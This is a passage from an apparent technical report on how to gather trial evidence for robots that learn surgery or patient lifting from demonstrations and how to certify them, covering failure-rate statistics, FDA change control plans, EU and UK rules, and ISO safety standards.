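| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A maker can't lower the upper limit on an operation's failure rate by counting tasks instead of operations. Completing 17 tasks on each of eight organs gives 136 successes, and if the tasks were independent, the upper limit would be 2.2% per task. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 tasks do, and 17 risks of 2.2% combine to the same 31% per operation.

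Small risks per task matter a lot for the same reason. A robot that failed one task in a hundred would fail about 16% of operations but still have a 25% chance of completing all eight operations. *SRT-H* makes a similar point about long procedures, which is one reason the robot was built to correct its own mistakes.

A larger trial with some failures can be more reassuring than a small perfect one. Two failures in 25 attempts would give an upper limit of 23% on the failure rate, lower than the limit from eight successes in eight attempts. Developers can collect such evidence faster on small tasks that are easy to repeat, such as suture following, in which a robot manages the thread while a surgeon stitches. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated imitation learning on this task and concluded that such assistance is feasible.

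### Operating on live animals

Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming* quotes the Guardian's objection that tests on dead pig gallbladders don't show how a robot would react to a patient who moves, breathes and bleeds. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, where a robot removed the appendix from live, anaesthetised rabbits.

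This robot learned from a surgeon. Yee and colleagues attached sensors to ordinary hand-held keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations, totaling 135 minutes, on four live rabbits. Because a rabbit has only one appendix, nearly all of the demonstrations were rehearsals without electric current, and only the last one on each animal included a real cut.

They then tried the robot on four other rabbits. In three, it went from the first approach to the final cut, made with an electrically heated instrument, without the surgeon touching the arm controls. In the fourth, before the learned policy had moved anything, a controller stopped one arm because its joints were in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

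The upper limit depends on what counts as a failure:

| What the trial is meant to test | Result | 95% upper limit on failure |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy | 3 successes in 3 | 63% |
| The whole robot finishing the job | 3 successes in 4 | 75% |
| The whole robot not killing the animal within a week | 4 successes in 4 | 53% |

A maker who chose the definition after the trial could pick the row with the most favorable result, so an assessor should insist on a written definition beforehand. A hospital would care most about the whole robot, because a good policy doesn't help the patient if the robot's arm is stuck.

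The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase from the video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The trial is therefore evidence of how the robot performs with a surgeon's help, but little evidence of how it would perform alone. According to UC San Diego, surgeons have also operated on live subjects with humanoid robots, but they controlled those robots remotely, so that work provides no evidence about learned policies.

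### A million hours without a failure

Some safety functions must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% at

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of one per million hours, the required test time T is three million hours, or 342 years of continuous operation. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 4.7 million hours.

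Suppose clipping and cutting take a robot six minutes. Three million hours would then take 30 million operations. Surgeons in the United States remove about 750,000 gallbladders a year, so the robot would have to do the clipping and cutting in every one of those operations for 40 years without a dangerous failure.

Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

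Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten testing to a practical length. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years. The rabbit robot's policy ran five times a second, so it is much closer to the system that receives ten inputs a second.

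Butler and Finelli were also sceptical about running several separately written programs and letting them vote, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently. The objection seems even stronger for learned policies, because two networks trained on the same 34 organs would have the same gaps in their training data and might well make the same mistake.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". But modest claims can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them. He worries that standards will leave out measurement for that reason, and that makers who only follow a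 standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

Ashmore's point applies well to surgery, where the existing risks are much higher than one in a billion. Showing that a robot seriously injures fewer than one patient in a thousand takes about 3,000 operations without a serious injury, which is a large but feasible trial. Trials can therefore provide useful evidence about a robot's complication rate, though they can't show that its emergency stop meets a high integrity level.

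### Getting by with fewer trials

An assessor can require fewer trials by counting earlier evidence. Suppose the assessor treats what is already known about a robot as equivalent to 100 successful operations. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3.0% before the trial, and eight more successes reduce it to 2.7%. Nearly all the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the assessor should put most of the effort into checking whether that evidence deserves to count.

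Retraining a robot can make earlier trial results much less relevant. Yee and colleagues ran their robot on a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes, and it never strained dangerously against the small opening through which each instrument enters the body. They then trained a new policy from scratch on recordings from live rabbits. The cadaver runs support the general design, but they did not test the policy that operated on live rabbits.

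Simulation can supply far more runs than any animal laboratory. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator, running each one 16 times for 15 seconds. The comparison exposed a serious flaw in the usual quick test, which measures how closely a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions on held-out data. A regulator who relied on that test would have approved the most dangerous design. As they let training alter more of the pretrained vision network, the prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the opening rose from 6% to 69%.

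The simulator was less reliable about absolute rates. The winning design strained against the opening in three of its 16 simulated runs, but never on the real equipment. The simulated organs used typical values for soft tissue, not values fitted to the rabbit. Here the simulator overestimated this risk, but an error in the other direction would be harder to notice because the robot would look safe. The winner reached the tissue and closed its jaws on it in 81% of runs, but with only 16 runs the 95% interval is 57% to 93%. Picking the best of 31 designs also tends to favour a lucky one, so an assessor should ask for new runs of the winner.

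*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses a different kind of simulator, a "world model" that generates video of what would happen if the robot followed its policy. People label the results and count the first surgical clip as a success only if, among other things, it stays on the tube when the applier opens. If the video breaks the laws of physics in a way that affects the outcome, they mark the run as a failure. This rule is suitably cautious, but it can't help with errors that look plausible. If the model has rarely been shown an artery that bleeds, it may generate a convincing video of one that doesn't, and an assessor would learn nothing about bleeding by generating more of them.

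Evidence can also build up while the robot is in use. Axel Krieger, one of the SRT-H researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could stop it and take over. A hospital might require close supervision for the first 300 operations and relax it gradually after 3,000. If nothing went wrong in the first 300, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 1%. But supervision makes the results harder to interpret, because when a surgeon steps in, nobody finds out whether the robot would have corrected itself. Counting every intervention as a failure is the safe choice, though it makes the robot look worse if its supervisor steps in too readily.

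Monitoring after sale covers the most operations. If robots did a tenth of American gallbladder removals, one year without a serious injury would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about one in 25,000. But patients are at risk while this evidence is collected. If the true rate were one in a thousand, about 75 people would be injured in that year, which is a good reason to start with fewer patients and closer supervision. If the learned policy changes, the count must start again, unless the maker can show that the old record still applies.

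### Which patients are in the trial

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use. That assumption is risky for any machine, and riskier for one with a wrong objective, because it will fail the same way every time the relevant situation comes up.

The patient-lifting robot that gives too little weight to pressure (w = 0.1) lifts light patients correctly but lifts every heavy patient too fast. If one patient in twenty is heavy, a trial with eight random patients has a 66% chance of including no heavy ones, in which case the robot will get a perfect score. A trial with 59 random patients has a 95% chance of including at least one heavy patient. As with a held-out test set, adding more light patients would not reveal the fault.

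Systematic failures are also easier to find than random ones if the tester knows where to look. One heavy patient, or a weighted dummy, is enough to reveal this robot's fault. However, the formula for the upper limit doesn't work for the overall failure rate if the tester deliberately chose difficult cases. An assessor needs a random sample of patients to estimate the overall rate, plus separate tests of the situations where the robot's objective is most likely to be wrong. Lowering the upper limit to 5% for each of 20 kinds of patient takes 59 successes per kind, or 1,180 in total.

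The gallbladder trial has a gap of this sort. Hansen and colleagues kept only organs with two separable tubes, leaving out about 10% because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. They don't mention whether they screened the eight test organs the same way. If they did, the trial provides no evidence about patients with unusual anatomy. Even if they didn't, there is a 43% chance that all eight were normal. A robot trained to clip and cut a left tube and then a right one has no demonstration to follow when there is a third, and it might make the same mistake in every patient who has one.

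The rabbit experiments include an example of systematic failure. On the cadaver, the software for recognising the phase of the operation typically jumped to the last phase within about ten seconds, because the images differed from those in its training data. More tests on the original images would not have revealed this. The mistake would have mattered, because in the simulator, replacing the correct phase with the output of software trained on demonstration video cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

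Before handing over control, Yee and colleagues compared six measurements of the instruments' starting position with the range in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measurements were outside that range, and the robot still finished. This is encouraging, but two rabbits are too few to establish how far outside the range the robot could safely start.

### What the FDA has cleared so far

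In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 38,000 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2023. They sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy and checked which ones had clinical test data.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
|---|---|---|---|
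| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | Generates a plan for the individual patient, under supervision | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with high or full autonomy | 0 | None |

Only 19 of the 49 robots, or 39%, had clinical data, though these included all three of the most autonomous. A surgeon directly controls most of the 49, and 44 reached the market through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the low share is less alarming than it looks. But Lee and colleagues warn about "predicate creep", in which each new device differs only a little from the last and the small differences add up to a very different machine.

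The Level 3 robots mill bone for knee and hip replacements, take prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles. The surgeon reviews the robot's plan and decides what it should do. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, places bone milling higher, at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine cuts the tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon watches.

Whichever level is right, these machines follow a plan that a person has approved before the cutting starts, so an inspector can compare the result with the plan. SRT-H chooses its movements during the operation, based on what its cameras show, so the clearance of a bone-milling robot is a poor precedent for a robot that learned to operate from demonstrations. In the two cleared robots whose machine-learning features the FDA recognised, those features helped with tasks such as camera control and measurement.

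Learned surgical policies still seem some way from routine use on people. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, notes a lack of clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. In September 2026, Nordqvist reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals.

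Before trials on people begin, someone will have to decide what to measure. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, another 2026 review, argues that no single number is enough and proposes a scorecard that covers technical performance, quality of movement, safety and clinical validity. The gallbladder trial measured whether the robot put the clips on and made the cuts. A surgeon would also want to know whether the clips still held a week later, which the trial couldn't test because it used dead organs.

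## How do medical regulators handle devices that keep learning?

If a robot passes 300 trials and then learns from new recordings, it is not exactly the same as the robot that was tested. The FDA addresses this by letting makers submit their planned changes for review along with the device. That approach could cover the patient-lifting robot, although the FDA did not design it for machines that infer their own objectives.

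### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm stays the same in use. If the lifting robot is locked and its weight on pressure, w, is 1.5, then w will still be 1.5 after ten thousand lifts unless the maker installs a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes as it gathers data, so an adaptive robot might adjust w every night using the lifts that nurses steered that day. Many devices fall in between, because their makers retrain the software from time to time and send out updates.

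One review before sale works well for a locked device, which does not keep learning in use. Under US rules, a maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. Retraining a robot that holds patients could easily affect safety, so a robot that learned every night might need a new submission every day. If the FDA ignored the changes, the robot in use would soon differ from the one it had cleared.

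In April 2019 an FDA discussion paper proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. A change that follows an authorised plan needs no new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explained what a plan for AI software should contain, and the FDA (2025) reissued it under the same title in August 2025.

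The December 2024 guidance was already final, though some summaries, such as Yoo (2025), describe it as initial and the August 2025 text as final. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, analysed the December text as final. The August version recommends the same three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The details below follow the 2024 text.

The guidance is not binding, but makers must follow an authorised plan. If a maker departs from the plan, its device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it.

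### What goes into a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same patient population, accepting the same kind of input from new equipment, and improving performance for a subgroup of the original patients.

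This part also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same update. If some hospitals will get their own versions, the maker describes the local conditions that justify them. The FDA will consider fully automatic updates, but it regards them as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go.

The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out and test each change. It has four components:

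- Data management covers how the maker will collect new data, decide what the right answer is for each case, and keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining.
- Performance evaluation covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
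- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the new version, inform users and monitor the results.

The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original. The second comparison keeps small losses from adding up. Suppose a robot succeeds in 98% of lifts, and an update passes if it is at most two percentage points worse than the last version. Ten updates could then reduce the success rate to 78%. If each update must also be at most two points worse than the original, the rate can't fall below 96%.

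When a new version fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. Baumhardt notes that the maker may test again if the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable, since a broken sensor can spoil a good test. But a reviewer should ask who decides on the cause, because a maker who can repeat a test often enough will eventually pass it by luck.

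In the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change and describes the benefits and risks. The maker also explains how the tests control those risks, how the changes affect one another, and what their combined effect is. For software that drives hardware, the FDA expects the maker to consider the effects on the hardware too.

The 2022 law also limits the "predicate creep" that worried Lee and colleagues, in which small differences between successive devices add up. When another maker claims that a new device is equivalent to an existing device with a plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

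### Which changes still need a new submission

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a health worker then enters into the machine. The maker's plan allows retraining to make the software work better for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. In one scenario, the maker collects the data, retrains the model, passes the planned tests and updates only the sites concerned. The maker doesn't need a new submission for this update.

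In another scenario, the change is the same, but the maker has to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The maker then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the change, because an authorised plan covers a change only if the maker also uses the authorised method.

A maker also needs a new submission for a significant change that the plan doesn't mention. The FDA's examples include using a new type of camera, selling a doctor's tool directly to patients, and adding a new group of patients. Changing the plan usually requires a submission too. Minor changes that never needed a submission still don't, and the maker just records them.

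None of the guidance's six worked examples involves a machine that physically handles a patient. The closest is an ultrasound system that adjusts its own imaging settings.

### A plan for ten more demonstrations

A maker can set up a plan only in a marketing submission. The FDA exempts ordinary powered patient lifts from premarket notification, but not lifts that use a fundamentally different technology, so a robot that learned to lift would probably need a submission. Suppose the FDA has cleared the robot for moving adults from bed to chair, with w at 1.5. Nurses at one hospital find it too slow for some patients and want to teach it with ten new demonstrations. The plan might contain the following.

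| Part of the plan | Entry for the lifting robot |
|---|---|
| Change and reason | The maker retrains the reward function on ten demonstrations from one hospital, at most twice a year, to shorten lifts without pressing harder on frail patients. |
| Limits | w stays between 1.2 and 1.8. The features, arms, grippers, pressure limit and emergency stop stay the same. |
| New recordings | At least three nurses take part, on a fully staffed ward. At least three of the patients are heavy. Each nurse confirms afterwards that the speed was right. |
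| Retraining | The maker pools the new recordings with the original ones and keeps the same prior and the same setting for the nurses' reliability, β. |
| Tests | The maker runs 600 lifts with dummies of different weights and compares the results with those of the cleared version and the latest version. |
| Pass marks | The success rate is at most two points below that of either version. Peak pressure stays below the fixed limit in every lift. |
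| Release | Only this hospital gets the update. A nurse supervises the first 59 lifts, and the maker restores the old version after any injury. |
| Impact assessment | The maker lists the patients who will now get a fast lift, the possible injuries, and the combined effect of all updates so far. |

The plan specifies heavy patients because ten random recordings could easily include none. The effect on w also depends on how the maker retrains. Pooled with 490 earlier recordings, the ten new ones make up 2% of the data and may barely change w. If the maker trains on the ten alone, recordings made in one hurried afternoon could change it a lot.

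Testing the update also takes more work than making the recordings. Suppose both versions really succeed in 98% of dummy lifts. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version is at most two percentage points worse, the maker needs about 600 lifts of each version. The maker can reuse the old version's results, but every update needs about 600 new lifts. This would be very slow for a hospital that wanted to teach its robot something every week.

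The FDA's advice to test on data from other sites doesn't suit a local update well. Nurses elsewhere may want w to be 1.5, so their recordings can't show whether 1.2 is right for this hospital. Holding back three of the ten local recordings for testing would leave only seven to learn from. The maker could sensibly test physical safety on dummies, with the same pass marks everywhere, and ask the hospital for extra recordings to check that the robot now does what the nurses there want.

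A robot that only copies its demonstrators has no w to limit. Its plan could limit speed, pressure and grip position, but fine-tuning a neural network on ten lifts may also change how the robot handles patients unlike those in the ten lifts, so the maker would have to repeat the tests for the whole range of patients.

### Better performance or a new use?

A change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Lowering w from 1.5 to 1.2 seems to do so, because the robot still moves the same adults from the same beds to the same chairs. It is harder to show that the robot performs better, because the update also changes the standard for measuring performance.

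Take a patient on whom a fast lift puts a pressure of 3. With the same lifting times as before, the scores are:

| | Fast lift | Slow lift | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version, w = 1.5 | −5.5 | −5.25 | Slow |
| Updated version, w = 1.2 | −4.6 | −4.8 | Fast |

Each version's choice scores higher than the other's under its own reward function, so if the maker measures performance with the newly learned one, the update will look like an improvement whatever the nurses taught it. A claim of better performance therefore has to rest on measurements that don't depend on w, such as peak pressure, lifting time, falls, and the judgement of nurses who didn't give the demonstrations.

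The FDA doesn't discuss inferred objectives in the guidance, and its definition of AI refers to systems that work towards "human-defined objectives". That wording suggests that the drafters had a fixed goal in mind, though a maker couldn't plausibly use it to escape regulation, since people still chose the task. The guidance lists the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise, among the parts of a model that a maker might change, so the plan can cover a change to the objective.

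The ventilator example is the best analogy. If the maker uses the learned reward function to decide which lifts are correct, that function is the reference standard, and new demonstrations change it. A plan that covered only "retraining to improve performance" would arguably not cover that change. The maker should list the change in w as a separate modification, with limits, and keep the outcome measures fixed.

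Some demonstrations would clearly teach a new use. If the ten recordings showed nurses lifting children, the robot would be serving patients outside its cleared population. If they showed nurses turning patients to prevent bedsores, the robot would be learning a new task. The FDA gives a similar example, in which a maker retrains software that detects when a patient becomes unstable and unexpectedly finds that it can now predict instability. Advertising the prediction requires a new submission.

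When the intended use stays the same, the size of a change matters more than what it is called. If the hospital's recordings moved w to 0.4, the robot would start lifting heavy patients fast. The maker would need a new submission because this change could significantly affect safety and falls outside the plan's limits.

### The product life cycle draft

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and on what to include in a marketing submission. It covers the first version of a device and later changes, and recommends how to describe the model, manage data, assess risk, validate performance and monitor the device after sale. Baumhardt thought the FDA should have finished this draft before the guidance on change control plans, because much of the advice on data and testing belongs in the draft. The FDA issued it for comment, not as final policy,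 so a maker should check for a final version before relying on it.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce content such as text and images. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it.

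The paper suggests grading risk on two scales. One is the harm that could follow from a wrong output. The other is how independently the device acts, and Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists its four levels:

- The device gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a risk score for future heart trouble.
- It directs someone to act, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care.
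- It acts under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

A lifting robot would be near the top of both scales, since it acts on the patient directly and a wrong movement could cause a serious fall. Its exact level would depend on how closely a nurse supervises it. A nurse at the bedside with a hand on the stop button is supervising the lift, but a nurse watching six robots on a screen may not be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing devices on them. It worries that a small difference in classification could greatly change what the maker has to do.

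The FDA also suggests assessing a device's "competency", somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages. In benchmarking, the maker runs the device on standard tests without patients. In clinical confirmation, the maker checks it under more realistic conditions, for instance through a study on patients or a "shadow deployment", in which the device produces outputs that nobody acts on. A shadow deployment of a lifting robot could show whether it would have chosen a fast or slow lift, but not whether the patient would have slipped.

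Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. Her more basic criticism is that makers are supposed to derive pass marks from written design requirements, but the paper doesn't explain how to write these for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. A learned objective raises the same problem, and benchmarking can't solve it unless someone has decided what a good lift is.

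The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather have makers show how well a device does each task, where it fails and what remains uncertain. This is the better approach for robots, because a robot that succeeds with light patients may still fail with heavy ones.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, and fear confusion among regulators. In the United States, the states license doctors, so a federal assessment that resembles licensing was bound to raise this question. Lenz thinks the ideas for review before sale fit existing procedures, but that some of the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers.

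The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz points out that the agency has offered makers this trade before but been reluctant to follow through. The trade would work less well for a robot taught by demonstration if its maker kept retraining it, because each update could restart the count of safe lifts.

The public sent more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health-care providers and device companies. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away. The FDA took five years and eight months to go from its 2019 paper to final guidance on change control plans. At that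 pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032.

The paper does not cover robots taught by demonstration as a class. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's definition of generative AI as models that imitate their input data to "generate derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio and text. A robot that infers a few weights and then plans its movements does not fit this definition. A robot that copies nurses does imitate its data, but the movements it produces are not obviously "content".

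It is less clear whether robots built on large pretrained models count as generative AI-enabled devices. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a device counts if generative methods or models are integral to its output or functionality. That could include a vision-language-action model adapted from a generative one, or the gallbladder robot, in which one network writes English instructions for another. Two robots that learned the same lift from the same nurses could then come under different rules because their networks differ, which would be odd. The FDA could avoid this by applying the two scales to any AI device that acts on a patient.

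The paper's questions about building on another company's model are relevant whatever the definition. The FDA asks how its expectations should apply when the maker doesn't control that model, and whether to monitor the model as well as the finished device. A lifting robot's maker could follow its own plan perfectly, and the robot could still behave differently if the supplier changed the base model.

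### Changes after approval in Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans. For the highest-risk devices, the maker needs its notified body's approval before making a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For devices in the middle risk classes, the maker must tell the notified body about any substantial changes it plans to its quality system or range of devices, and the notified body decides whether to assess them further. A maker can discuss future updates with its notified body, but the regulation gives it no general right to make them without going back to that body.

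In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would introduce predetermined change control plans, with the notified body in roughly the role that the FDA has in the United States. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first conformity assessment.

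Most of this might not apply to the lifting robot. EU guidance puts ordinary patient hoists in class I, the lowest, where the maker generally declares conformity without a notified body. If a learned lifting robot stayed in that class, no independent body would review its updates under the medical-device rules, however much they changed its objective. A hospital that retrained the robot itself could take on the maker's legal duties, because the Medical Device Regulation assigns them to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

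Great Britain still uses rules based on the older EU directives. Under these rules, makers of many devices need an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, to agree to significant changes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked on adaptive AI for several years under the name Project Ship of Theseus. In October 2023 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing five principles for change control plans. The plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life.

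These principles are advice and don't give British makers the legal exemption that Congress gave American ones. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes officials from both countries' regulators discussing new frameworks for generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

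## Can a robot be certified without certifying what it learned?

A robot can be certified without certifying what it learned, but only against harms that a simple limit on speed, force or distance can prevent. If a separate safety function reliably stops a robot arm before it reaches anyone, an assessor can certify that function and ignore what the arm learned. The certificate also stays valid when the arm learns something new, which would save much of the retesting that medical updates need. This approach doesn't work for harms that depend on the robot's objective, and it is difficult for robots that are dangerous when they stop.

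### From a task to a safety function

Robot safety standards start from a stated task. Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to hand metal brackets to a worker. The integrator, the company that installs the arm, lists the ways the arm could hurt someone, such as hitting the worker's head or trapping a hand against the table. The integrator estimates how severe and how likely each injury is, then reduces the risk by changing the design (such as rounding the gripper's edges), adding guards or safety functions, and warning about any remaining risk. ISO 12100 describes this process for all machinery. ISO 10218 adds requirements for industrial robots, with one part for the maker of the arm and another for the integrator.

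The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to reach PL d on the ISO 13849 scale, which means at most one dangerous failure per million hours. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2025 edition, which lowers the requirement to PL b for small, slow robots. To qualify, a robot must have an arm that weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. All other industrial robots still need PL d.

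Some robots touch people in normal use. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, based on the threshold of pain. It set separate limits for trapping a body part and for a brief blow from which the body part can recoil. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of it and kept the values. The table of limits is still only informative, but integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures.

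The patient-lifting robot falls outside ISO 10218, which excludes healthcare robots and equipment for lifting people. ISO 13482, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is a closer fit because it covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. But the edition that will replace it, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is not intended for medical applications, and a 2024 draft of that edition, CEN's *Robotics*, contains no requirements for transporting people. The final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025, and ISO had not published the new edition by June 2026. The lifting robot's maker could borrow methods from these standards but couldn't simply claim to comply with one.

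### Teaching a task after the assessment

Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, argued that assessing a robot's safety before use conflicts with teaching it new tasks on the spot. Under the draft of ISO/TS 15066, experts would have to assess the finished hardware, software, workplace and task, and predict every hazard, before anyone used the robot. But a worker who teaches a robot by demonstration defines the task after that assessment is over.

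Suppose a worker teaches the bracket arm to hand over screwdrivers. The arm moves at the same speed and still pushes with at most 50 N. That force produces a pressure of 5 N/cm² through 10 cm² of blunt gripper, but 5,000 N/cm² through a screwdriver tip of 1 mm². The integrator's measurements for brackets no longer show that contact is safe, even though nobody has changed the arm or its force limit.

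Checking the worker's demonstration wouldn't solve this problem, because the robot may do the task differently. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum but moved its hand quite differently from the demonstrator, because its grip and hand structure were different. Learning by trial and error can be dangerous too, because the robot has to try some bad actions, perhaps with the worker standing next to it. The force of an impact also varies from person to person, so Eder and colleagues suggest that a robot may need calibrating for each worker.

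The 2025 edition leaves this conflict in place and may make it worse. It drops the term "collaborative robot" because whether people can safely work with a robot depends on the application, which includes the task program and the objects the robot handles. The list of activities that integrators must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application, so a newly taught task would often need a new assessment. An integrator could reduce the work by assessing a family of tasks in advance, such as handing over any blunt part that weighs less than 2 kg. This seems a sensible compromise, but it would require some way to stop the worker from teaching the arm to hand over objects outside that family, such as screwdrivers.

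Another answer is to do some of the checking while the robot is working. Eder and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for this, called just-in-time certification. Engineers write the safety requirements in a formal language and derive a monitor from them, a program that checks the robot's behaviour as it happens and blocks violations. This is much easier than checking everything the robot might ever do, because the monitor has to check only the robot's current behaviour.

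In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that a robot should check whether it is still operating within the limits of its certificate. It would carry a "safety model" of those limits and a "self model" of how its parts should behave. If a sensor that normally sends 20 readings a second starts sending 10, the robot can recognise the fault and alert its operator or rely on other sensors. The term "self-certification" is a little misleading, because Fisher and colleagues don't expect the robot to issue itself a new certificate.

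Both proposals depend on somebody having written the right requirement. A monitor that checks force but not pressure would let the arm hand over the screwdriver point first.

### Keeping the learned controller out of the safety function

The usual solution is to treat the learned controller as untrusted. It can request any movement, but a separate safety function built from conventional parts limits what the robot does. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one such function, a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop.

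| Part of the safety function | What it does | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers that someone has pressed the emergency stop | 0.9 |
| Evaluation | A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, orders the stop | 5.0 |
| Reaction | Two heavy-duty switches, called contactors, cut the power | 1.45 |
| Total | | 7.35 |

The total is one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, which is better than PL e requires. The learned controller doesn't appear in the calculation because the contactors cut the power whatever it commands, so retraining it doesn't change the failure rate. To protect people who walk up to the robot, an integrator can replace the button with a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone who crosses it.

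This is true only if the learned controller can't change the safety settings. The 2025 edition helps by requiring checksums, which reveal changes to settings such as the maximum speed. It also requires makers and integrators to assess the threat of cyberattack. Software boundaries on the arm's movement are now full safety functions, so an engineer can use them in place of a physical stop if they meet the required performance level.

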